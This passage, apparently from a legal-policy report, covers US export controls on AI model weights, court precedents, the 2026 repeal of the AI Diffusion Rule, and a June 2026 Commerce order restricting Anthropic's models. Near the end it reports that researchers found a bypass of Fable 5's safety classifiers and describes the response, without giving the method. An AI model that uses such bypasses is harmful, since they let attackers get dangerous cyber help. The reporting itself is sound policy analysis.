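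The company could therefore lawfully get the file to its Brazilian customer by publishing it for everyone. The rule makes more sense as a control on theft and resale than as a way to keep dangerous weights out of the wrong hands. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training has a strong commercial reason not to give the model away, and BIS assessed that developers held the most advanced closed-weight models closely. The rule relied on that reason to prevent publication and added no restriction of its own.

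### Encryption in the 1990s

BIS could have tried to close this gap, because its own regulations contain a precedent. For much of the 1990s, strong encryption software was on the State Department's munitions list, and Americans needed a licence to send it abroad. After the programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991 and copies spread abroad, federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

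The controls also used a number, the length of the encryption key in bits, to separate weak products from strong ones. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Companies could export many products with 40-bit keys fairly easily. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. Faster computers soon made both lengths insecure. In 1997 a graduate student broke a 40-bit key in a few hours, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a purpose-built machine.

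In November 1996, President Clinton moved export control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department through Executive Order 13026. The department's new rules removed encryption software from the exclusion for published material and treated posting it on the internet as an export, unless the person posting it took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. Printed books remained exempt. Zimmermann's supporters printed the source code of PGP in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the pages back into a computer.

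By then foreign companies were selling hundreds of encryption products, and American companies complained that the controls were losing them sales without improving security. In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed most of the controls. Companies could export mass-market encryption after a one-time review, and people could post source code publicly if they told the government where it was. The EAR still impose conditions on published encryption software that they don't impose on other published software.

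So BIS can narrow the published-item exclusion by regulation. The encryption controls also led to lawsuits against the government, and those cases are still the best guide to how judges might treat a ban on publishing weights.

### The encryption cases

The State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which included source code for encryption programs, but not a floppy disk holding the same code. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal district court in Washington upheld the refusal. It assumed that the code was protected speech, but found that the government was regulating the disk because of what the software could do abroad, regardless of the ideas it expressed. The appeals court sent the case back without ruling on the constitutional question, after control over encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department.

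Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who sued as a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle, with its source code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It treated the licensing system as a prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes a speaker get official permission first. It found the system unlawful because officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadline or meaningful court review.

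*Bernstein* is weak authority, although it is famous for establishing that code is speech. The full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a new appellate ruling. The panel also hadn't addressed object code, which people can barely read.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which communicates even though many people can't read it. That holding stands, but Junger did not win outright. The court said the government could regulate code under intermediate scrutiny because code also performs functions, and it sent the case back for the lower court to consider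 the relaxed export rules.

Under that standard the government must show a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas. It must also show that the harm is real, that the rule would directly reduce it, and that the rule doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. A ban on publication can meet this standard. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

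### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 a Texas company called Defense Distributed posted files for 3D printing a plastic pistol. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in about two days. The State Department then told the company that it might need export approval, and the company took the files down and later sued.

In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to let the company repost the files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that waiting would only delay the company if it eventually won, but that nobody could get the files back if the company reposted them and then lost. It did not decide whether the files were speech. Judge Edith Jones, dissenting, thought the government was violating the First Amendment. The majority's argument would apply equally well to model weights, and a government trying to stop their release would make it again.

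The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued and a judge in Seattle blocked the change. In 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms to the Commerce Department's list. It also changed the definition of "published" so that gun files posted online remain subject to the EAR if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. After a further dispute, the Ninth Circuit let the transfer take effect in 2021.

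The EAR can therefore already require a licence to post a file on a public website. The requirement depends on whether a machine can use the file directly, and a file of model weights would easily meet a similar test.

### Are weights speech?

The case for protection starts from the fact that weights are information. Researchers publish them so that others can check results and study how a model works, which is how scientists ordinarily communicate. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about records of doctors' prescriptions, the Supreme Court wrote that creating and spreading information counts as speech. BIS may have strengthened the case for protection by classifying weights as technology, which the EAR define as information. Clinton's 1996 order had told officials not to treat encryption software as technology, because the government wanted to control it for what it did. The text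 at AGORA lists that order among the legal authorities for the January 2025 rule.

The case against treating weights as speech is that nobody wrote them in any ordinary sense. An optimisation process set billions of numbers, and no expert can read them the way Junger's colleagues could read his programs. Most people who download the weights want to run them. On this view, weights are closer to object code or a player-piano roll than to a musical score. The researchers are partly right, since some scientists do study weights directly, but those scientists are a small share of the people who use open-weight models.

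A court could follow *Junger* and give the weights some protection, then look at the particular ban, without choosing one description of weights for every purpose. A licence requirement for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be vulnerable if officials could refuse or delay for almost any reason, as in *Bernstein*. ECRA weakens the government's position further because it exempts BIS from most of the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies, although courts can still hear constitutional claims. A ban on publishing one model would be much more likely to be upheld if the model had given real help with a biological weapon in tests and the ban came with a short deadline and prompt review.

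Evidence would matter a great deal, because the government has to show that the harm is more than conjecture. A challenger could quote NTIA on how hard it is to measure the marginal risk of open weights, but NTIA was writing about the models of mid-2024. A government defending a ban would present tests of the model whose release it wanted to stop. Judges have sometimes been willing to delay publication when the feared harm is extreme. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily blocked *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case when another publication printed similar information.

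A control on private transfers, like the 2025 one, is easier to defend than a ban on publication. A company that sends a secret file to one paying customer is not addressing the public, so it has a weak claim to be taking part in a debate. A foreign customer who loses access suffers a mostly commercial loss. The exemption for published weights therefore let BIS avoid its hardest constitutional fight, whether or not officials intended this.

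### Bills on exporting and releasing models

In May 2024 Representative Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced the ENFORCE Act. It would have amended ECRA to give BIS explicit power to control AI systems that threatened national security, and to require Americans to get licences before helping foreigners with them. Supporters thought existing law made it too hard to control AI models, especially open-weight ones. The bill would not have banned publication, but it would have given BIS stronger statutory authority if the agency later tried to restrict open weights. Any such restriction would still have faced the constitutional objections.

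The committee approved the bill 43 to 3 that month, but the full House never voted on it, and it expired with that Congress on 3 January 2025. Ten days later, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule under its existing powers.

California came closer to legally limiting the release of models. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have barred developers from making such a model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. The ban would have applied to hosted access as well as published weights, but developers have fewer ways to reduce the risk after they publish weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models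 and took too little account of how people would use them.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban the export of American AI technology to China. Critics said the bill could make it a crime to publish an open-weight model, because anyone in China can download a published model. That September, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed barring developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The Senate did not vote on either bill in 2025.

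## How the rule was abandoned and then repealed, 2025 to 2026

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS did not repeal the rule until November 2026. The control on weights therefore remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, although many accounts called the May announcement a rescission.

### The announcement of May 2025

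Even trade lawyers used "rescinded" loosely. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as rescinded, while WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) reports more accurately that the Commerce Department had "signaled its intention to rescind" it. An agency repeals a regulation by publishing another rule in the Federal Register, and BIS had issued only a press release and some guidance.

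BIS could have repealed the rule quickly, because ECRA exempts the agency from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments before changing a regulation. But BIS had promised a replacement rule, and it seems to have put off the repeal until it had one.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule while its formal rescission was pending, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Companies had to rely on that instruction in the meantime.

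### Eighteen months on paper

From 15 May 2025, the regulations still required the American developer in the earlier example to get a licence before sending a closed-weight model above the compute threshold to a bank in São Paulo. In practice, the developer could send the model without one and expect BIS to do nothing. Some companies probably had such models by then. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3, released that February, above the threshold.

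Kessler's instruction gave companies good but incomplete protection. A later under secretary could have withdrawn it, and it did not bind the Justice Department, which prosecutes export crimes. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a new administration could have reviewed old transfers. But a company that had relied on a public announcement could have argued that it had no fair warning, and prosecutors would have struggled to show that it broke the law wilfully.

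Companies had less idea what BIS planned to do next. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted in June 2025 that BIS had not specifically addressed the controls on weights, and that they might disappear or come back in another form. The uncertainty was reasonable, because BIS had kept its older chip controls on China and could also have kept the licence requirement for weights sent there while dropping it for Brazil. The later clarification that National Law Review mentions was about the older computing controls.

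The decision not to enforce ECCN 4E091 also affected cloud firms. In October 2023, BIS acknowledged that Chinese companies might rent the advanced chips they could not buy, and said it was still considering how to respond. The weights control became part of its response, because a cloud firm that trained a large closed-weight model for a Chinese customer had to consider where the weights would go. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* argues that BIS reopened this gap by dropping a working rule before it had a replacement.

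In place of the rule, BIS issued a policy statement on 13 May warning companies about supplying chips, or American help, to train models for customers in China and the other Country Group D:5 countries. Such work was now a red flag, and the company needed a licence if it knew that the model might be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The 2025 rule had required cloud firms to consider whether the customer meant to take the weights abroad. That was easier to check, because a cloud firm can ask a customer where a file is going but may have no good way of finding out what a general-purpose model will eventually be used for.

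### Objections to the rule, and its defenders

According to Cassidy Levy Kent's summary of BIS's press release, the agency thought the rule burdened companies unnecessarily, "stifled American innovation", and caused friction with countries it had relegated to "second-tier" status.

Industry had been saying much the same since January. Nvidia, which designs most of the advanced chips used for AI, called the rule misguided and complained that it would control technology already found in gaming computers. In February Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, warned that customers in countries such as Poland and Switzerland could no longer count on getting enough American computing power and might turn to China for it. According to Morrison Foerster, critics feared more broadly that foreign competitors would fill the gap and catch up with American industry.

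The administration also had a deal to make. While President Trump was visiting the Middle East that week, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus that would reportedly need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The Emirates were in the rule's middle group. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* puts the basic quota for each country in that group at 50,000 chips, or 100,000 if its government reached an agreement with Washington, although data centres with BIS's advance approval could get more.

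Unlike others in the industry, Anthropic urged the government in April 2025 to keep the rule with some changes, because it thought access to chips would decide who led in AI. It wanted BIS to let fewer chips go to middle-group countries without a licence, but to offer more to those with secure data centres. It also asked for more money for enforcement, citing chip smuggling into China.

Both sides were arguing mainly about chips. A Polish company that wanted to build a large data centre could lose out as soon as the chip quotas applied, but one that wanted to use an American model could still do so over the internet, because the rule did not restrict hosted access. The presumption of denial for weights also applied to Poland, but probably few Polish companies had expected an American developer to hand over its most valuable file.

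Some objections did apply to weights. Gibson Dunn had criticized BIS's claim of authority over models trained abroad on American-designed chips. The complaint about burden also had some merit, because the rule required records and secure facilities. These were reasons to narrow the control, but they did not address BIS's original concern about theft.

BIS could have met the allies' complaint by scrapping the quotas and adding more countries to the favoured list, while keeping 4E091 for the rest. But the weights control would then have achieved much less, because without the quotas, companies in places like the Emirates could have trained frontier models of their own. The risk of theft would still have been an argument for the control, but it is a better argument for security standards than for a ban on sending weights to friendly countries.

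### Promoting open weights and American exports

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which encouraged developers to release open-weight models. The plan left the choice to each developer but called for the government to create a "supportive environment" for open models, partly on the grounds that they could become global standards and so had strategic value. This went further than NTIA's wait-and-see position of a year earlier.

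The plan's support for open weights did not settle what would happen to 4E091, since a government can encourage companies to publish some models and still control private transfers of others. The control was harder to reconcile with the plan's other aim of exporting the whole American "stack" of chips, models and software to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. An ally that wants to run an American model in its own data centre needs a copy of the weights there. Under the binding text of the 2025 rule, BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to the licence application if the ally's company was headquartered in India, for example.

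In March 2026 reporters learned that the administration was discussing a new licensing system for chips, and some described it as a return of the 2025 rule. The Commerce Department denied this in a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware, calling the old rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". Under the system being discussed, a buyer of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors would get a quick review, while a buyer planning a cluster of 200,000 would have to invest in American AI infrastructure. Tom's Hardware thought parts of this would be more burdensome than the 2025 rule. Three months later the department restricted two of Anthropic's models by letter.

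### The repeal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed the rule through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule deleted ECCN 4E091, licence exception AIA, and the foreign direct product rule for weights in section 734.9(l), as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out. It also removed the country tiers. BIS kept a few of the 2025 rule's chip provisions, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

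In its summary of the new rule, BIS points out that it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and says it is now formalising the decision it announced in May 2025. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention weights. (A recent executive order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".) Lawyers took much the same view of the repeal as BIS. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) concludes that it "largely formalizes the existing position", which is a fair description of its immediate effect on what companies could do.

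BIS also says in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Agencies rarely announce that someone else wrote their regulations, and WilmerHale reads the statement as evidence that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

### From weights to rented chips

The new rule is mainly about Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after BIS restricted sales to China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the chips, but it appeared they could lawfully use them remotely.

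Under the new section 744.24, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case. Sellers must obtain information about the data centre's customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information and the seller can't resolve the doubt, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. The requirement can also apply after a sale, if the data centre takes on Chinese customers.

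BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of a chip's computing power. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit. That is a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. In 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million units amount to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, reaching the old threshold for weights would take

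10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds,

or more than ten years. The new control therefore applies to clusters far too small to produce, in any useful time, a model that 4E091 would have covered. It applies to running models as well as training them, with an exemption for systems that only recommend products or content.

It can also affect hosted access, which the 2025 rule did not restrict. In the preamble, BIS counts computing power as provided "for" a Chinese company when a data centre's customer is supplying AI models to that company. Suppose a Singaporean firm rents a large cluster in Malaysia and uses it to run a model for clients in Shanghai. If the capacity devoted to those clients exceeds the limit, the data centre may need a licence, even though nobody has sent the model's weights to China.

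A data centre that already served such customers above the limit has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Separately, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American or has an American parent and the supplier files monthly reports.

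BIS also claims that part of this was already law. Since 2023, companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. BIS now says that the phrase always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company bought them or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power, and it invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. This is hard to reconcile with what BIS wrote in October 2023, when it was still considering how to deal with rented computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions "contestable".

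BIS's authority is also in doubt. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access to chips. Congress did not pass the bill, and BIS went ahead anyway. A court might find that BIS can attach conditions to chips it already controls, but cannot require a licence for the service of renting them out.

The new control is also limited to chips that have left the United States, as *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains. A Chinese company could rent thousands of chips in Virginia, train a closed-weight model on them and download it to Beijing. Under 4E091, the company would have needed a licence for the download if the model was above the threshold. After the repeal, the cloud firm and its customer are mainly constrained by the general rules on dangerous end uses and restricted companies.

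### What still applies to weights

At the start of December 2026, the United States had no general export control specific to model weights. Without a licence, a developer could send the weights of its best closed model to the bank in São Paulo, and usually to an ordinary commercial company in Beijing. The engineer's Brazilian colleague could open the file whether or not he was a permanent employee. Export law no longer set a security standard for copies stored abroad, and training on American-designed chips no longer by itself brought a French developer's model under American jurisdiction.

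Unpublished American weights are still subject to the EAR, normally as EAR99 items now that they no longer have their own entry. A developer therefore needs a licence to send them to a company on the Entity List or to most embargoed destinations, such as Iran. It also needs a licence for any recipient if it knows the weights will help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Treasury sanctions may apply too. None of these rules depends on the amount of computation used in training. Published weights remain outside the EAR, as they were under the rule.

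BIS also kept its power to tell an individual company, through an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS can do this even if the control list does not cover the items.

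## The June 2026 order restricting access to Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter that required a licence before any foreign national could access its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The department had used such a letter in April 2025 to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chips going to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and according to National Law Review, the company's securities filing is the only public record of that letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent these letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers, and that a public rule often follows. The letter to Anthropic instead covered all foreign nationals and a service used over the internet.

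### The ten days before the letter

In its executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House had just set up a voluntary framework in which developers could let the government examine certain advanced models before release. Reviews could take up to 30 days and would focus on cyber capabilities and other national security concerns. As Mondaq points out, the order expressly created no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. Officials still had to decide which models would count as "covered frontier models" and set the review procedures.

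Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available and gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, much as it had limited an earlier version in April. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped it test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total. A person close to the company told Karen Freifeld of Reuters that the government had approved the release.

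Three days later the government changed its mind, after learning that researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

### The letter and the shutdown

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes its demand that Anthropic apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, including deemed exports, and before any reexport or transfer within a foreign country. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He said there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, but Anthropic complained that he gave no details.

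The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as people abroad, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. A Canadian on a work visa in Chicago, for example, could no longer ask Fable 5 a question without a licence. An internet address does not reveal a person's nationality, and Anthropic had no other reliable way to check it in real time. According to Mondaq, the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover, and left its other models running. It later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

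Anthropic's staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer. Under the main terms, quoted by Reddie in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

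The second letter did not restore access to Fable 5, the model Anthropic had built for the public, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes some sense, because the government had approved the recipients of Mythos 5, a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but could not approve everyone with a Fable 5 account.

The government ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the third letter, in which Lutnick told Brown that the change also covered deemed exports. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with an added safeguard. Mythos 5 returned less widely, and Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government on access for more of its American and international partners.

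### The legal theory

The government has not published the letters. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, found that Lutnick relied on one section of the statute and one of the regulations. With the assumptions needed to apply them to Anthropic's models, the argument runs as follows:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
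2. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR, if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.
3. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are items of this kind, because an AI model is "technology".
4. Letting a foreign national use the models over the internet is an export of them.

Each of the first two steps offers a separate source of power, so the order could have stood if one of them had failed. It needed the third and fourth steps to reach Anthropic's ordinary customers.

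#### Emerging technology

Section 4817 allows interim controls, including letters telling a person that an export needs a licence, but only for technologies that the government has already identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. In that process, officials must consider whether other countries are developing the same technology and whether a control would limit its spread.

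Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had followed the required process and, if not, why he thought he could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). It is hard to see how he could have followed it for two models that were three days old, and the department published nothing about the episode in the Federal Register. The government could have pointed to BIS's November 2018 request for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology, but that notice covered a whole field of research and did not identify anything for control.

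#### Military intelligence

Section 744.22(b) is a better basis for the order because BIS can use it without any public process. It also covers any item subject to the EAR, so the models didn't need their own entry on the control list. The Mayer Brown lawyers accept that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave BIS factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence services.

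The regulation concerns military intelligence in named countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick used it to restrict civilians in countries such as Portugal. The government's best defence is the risk of diversion, since anyone can open an account from anywhere and an intelligence officer in Beijing can pose as a customer in Toronto. But he can also pose as a customer in Ohio, whom the order did not restrict. The risk of false identities also does not explain why Anthropic needed a licence for foreign researchers on its own staff, since it knew who they were. The Mayer Brown lawyers say that a worldwide requirement on these grounds, regardless of country or use, has no precedent.

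#### The model as technology

ECRA defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of another item. According to the Mayer Brown lawyers, Lutnick did not say what that other item was. They also think this was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition does include the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, when the word had nothing to do with systems like these.

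*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model. The weights fit the law best, because BIS had already classified them as technology in 2025 and a person with a copy has the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly have affected foreign employees, including, as Rozenshtein notes, some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

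Some of a model's answers might also count as technology under existing export rules. If a model gives a foreign user information needed to develop or use a controlled tool for cyberattacks, sending that answer could be an export. This supports a control on certain answers but not on the whole service, because a Canadian developer who asks Fable 5 to tidy up code for a legal document, for example, receives no such information.

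#### Use as an export

The order therefore depended on treating use of the model as an export, regardless of what the model outputs. Under the EAR, a company releases technology to a foreign person by letting that person inspect something in a way that reveals the technology, or by conveying it in speech or writing. A person typing questions to Fable 5 sees answers and learns almost nothing about the weights. Reddie describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology.

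BIS's three advisory opinions on cloud computing all count against the government's position. The 2009 opinion covered renting out computing power, the 2011 opinion covered the foreign staff who run a cloud firm's servers, and the 2014 opinion covered software that customers use remotely without downloading it. In each case BIS looked for a transfer of controlled technology or software, and it did not treat remote use alone as a transfer. The colleague in Dublin who only sends questions to a server in Oregon is in much the same position as the customers in the 2014 opinion.

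These opinions are not regulations, and BIS can change its position. Each opinion also addresses the facts of the company that requested it, and nobody in 2014 asked about a model that could find software flaws. But the cloud industry had relied on the opinions for years, and the Mayer Brown lawyers noted that the opinions were still on BIS's website after the order. A court would normally expect an agency to acknowledge a change in position and give reasons for it.

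Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November. Rozenshtein and the Mayer Brown lawyers both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not reach remote access. Their inference is reasonable, but the bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have, and a House vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

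The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for foreign employees who could access the weights and weakest for customers, who made up nearly everyone it affected.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the US government over the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Part of its software team worked in Canada and had lost access to Fable 5. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion wanted the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction against enforcing it. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under ECRA and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the suit and did not bring its own case against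 the order.

No judge ruled on the argument. Legion dropped its claims in early July, days after news that the government had withdrawn the directive (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The suit might have struggled anyway, because ECRA exempts BIS from most of the ordinary statute on judicial review. Legion would probably have had to show that the department had clearly exceeded its powers, which is harder than showing that it had misread the law or given poor reasons.

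The licence requirement of 12 June no longer applies, and the exemptions of 26 June no longer matter. But the government did not concede that it had lacked the power to impose the requirement. It could send another letter at any time, to Anthropic or any other developer, and a court would have no earlier ruling to rely on. BIS has since given itself another such power. WilmerHale notes that the November 2026 rule on rented chips has its own is-informed provision, which lets BIS notify individual companies that they need a licence for specified items.

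### A letter instead of a rule

When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the 2025 control on model weights, ECCN 4E091, was still in the regulations, but BIS was not enforcing it. The June 2026 order had little in common with that control.

| | ECCN 4E091 | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Published rule | Unpublished letter |
| Who had to comply | Any company with covered weights | Anthropic |
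| What it controlled | Closed weights above a compute threshold | Two named models |
| Hosted access | No new restriction | Licence for every foreign person |
| Favoured countries | Yes | None |
| Foreign employees | Many exempt | Covered, until Lutnick exempted Anthropic's own for Mythos 5 |
| In force | Never enforced | 18 days |

National Law Review noted that summer that the department could resume enforcing the old rule without new rulemaking or notice. That would have been a much less surprising use of export law, but it would not have stopped any customer from using Fable 5. It also would not have affected most of Anthropic's foreign staff, because BIS had exempted the permanent employees of American companies.

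Because 4E091 was a published rule, a developer could calculate whether its model would be covered before training it. After 12 June, Google or OpenAI could not have learned from the letter which abilities had triggered it. The members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the ability that worried him was unique to Anthropic's models, whether he had tested other companies' models by the same standard, and what it would take to lift the requirement.

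The Mayer Brown lawyers suggest a middle course, in which BIS would publish a control in the temporary 0Y521 series once it knew which technical features it was worried about. In January 2020, BIS used the series for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images, requiring a licence for export to every country except Canada. A 0Y521 entry can take effect quickly, and all developers would learn from it what the government considers dangerous. But it would not settle whether hosted access is an export, because BIS would still have to show that somebody had exported the listed model.

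The order shared one gap with 4E091. Section 744.22 applies only to items subject to the EAR, which do not include published technology. If Anthropic had posted the weights of Fable 5 on a public website, it could have argued that the model was no longer covered by the regulations. The government would surely have replied that the posting was itself an unlicensed transfer to foreigners. Anthropic did not want to publish its most valuable product, so neither argument was tested.

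### Safeguards as a condition of access

Export control usually depends on what an item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. In June 2026, access also came to depend on how well the provider could stop customers from misusing the model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, so the case for restricting Fable 5 rested on the safeguards around it.

Those safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who finds a small weakness is still unlikely to get anything dangerous. To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says stops the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic admits that the new classifier also interferes more often with ordinary programming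 work.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is unclear what standard the old ones had failed to meet. Lutnick published no required success rate, and Anthropic thinks perfect protection is probably impossible for any developer. It warned that if any narrow bypass were grounds for recalling a model, companies would essentially have to stop releasing new ones.

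Anthropic responded by proposing a scale for grading bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A bypass would score higher if it gave an attacker more than existing tools do, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, and was easy to find. By Anthropic's account, the bypass that led to the order would score low on the first criterion, because at least eight other models, including several older ones, could match the most serious result in the Amazon report. The scale could give officials a threshold for acting, but it has no legal force, and the companies drafting it would benefit from a high threshold.

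The company also promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for government testing. Anthropic says these commitments partly continue earlier work, and it probably would have made some of them anyway. Still, Lutnick cited the company's promise to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases when he eased the restrictions on 26 June. The executive order had made this kind of cooperation voluntary, but ten days after it was issued, Anthropic was negotiating while its best models were switched off.

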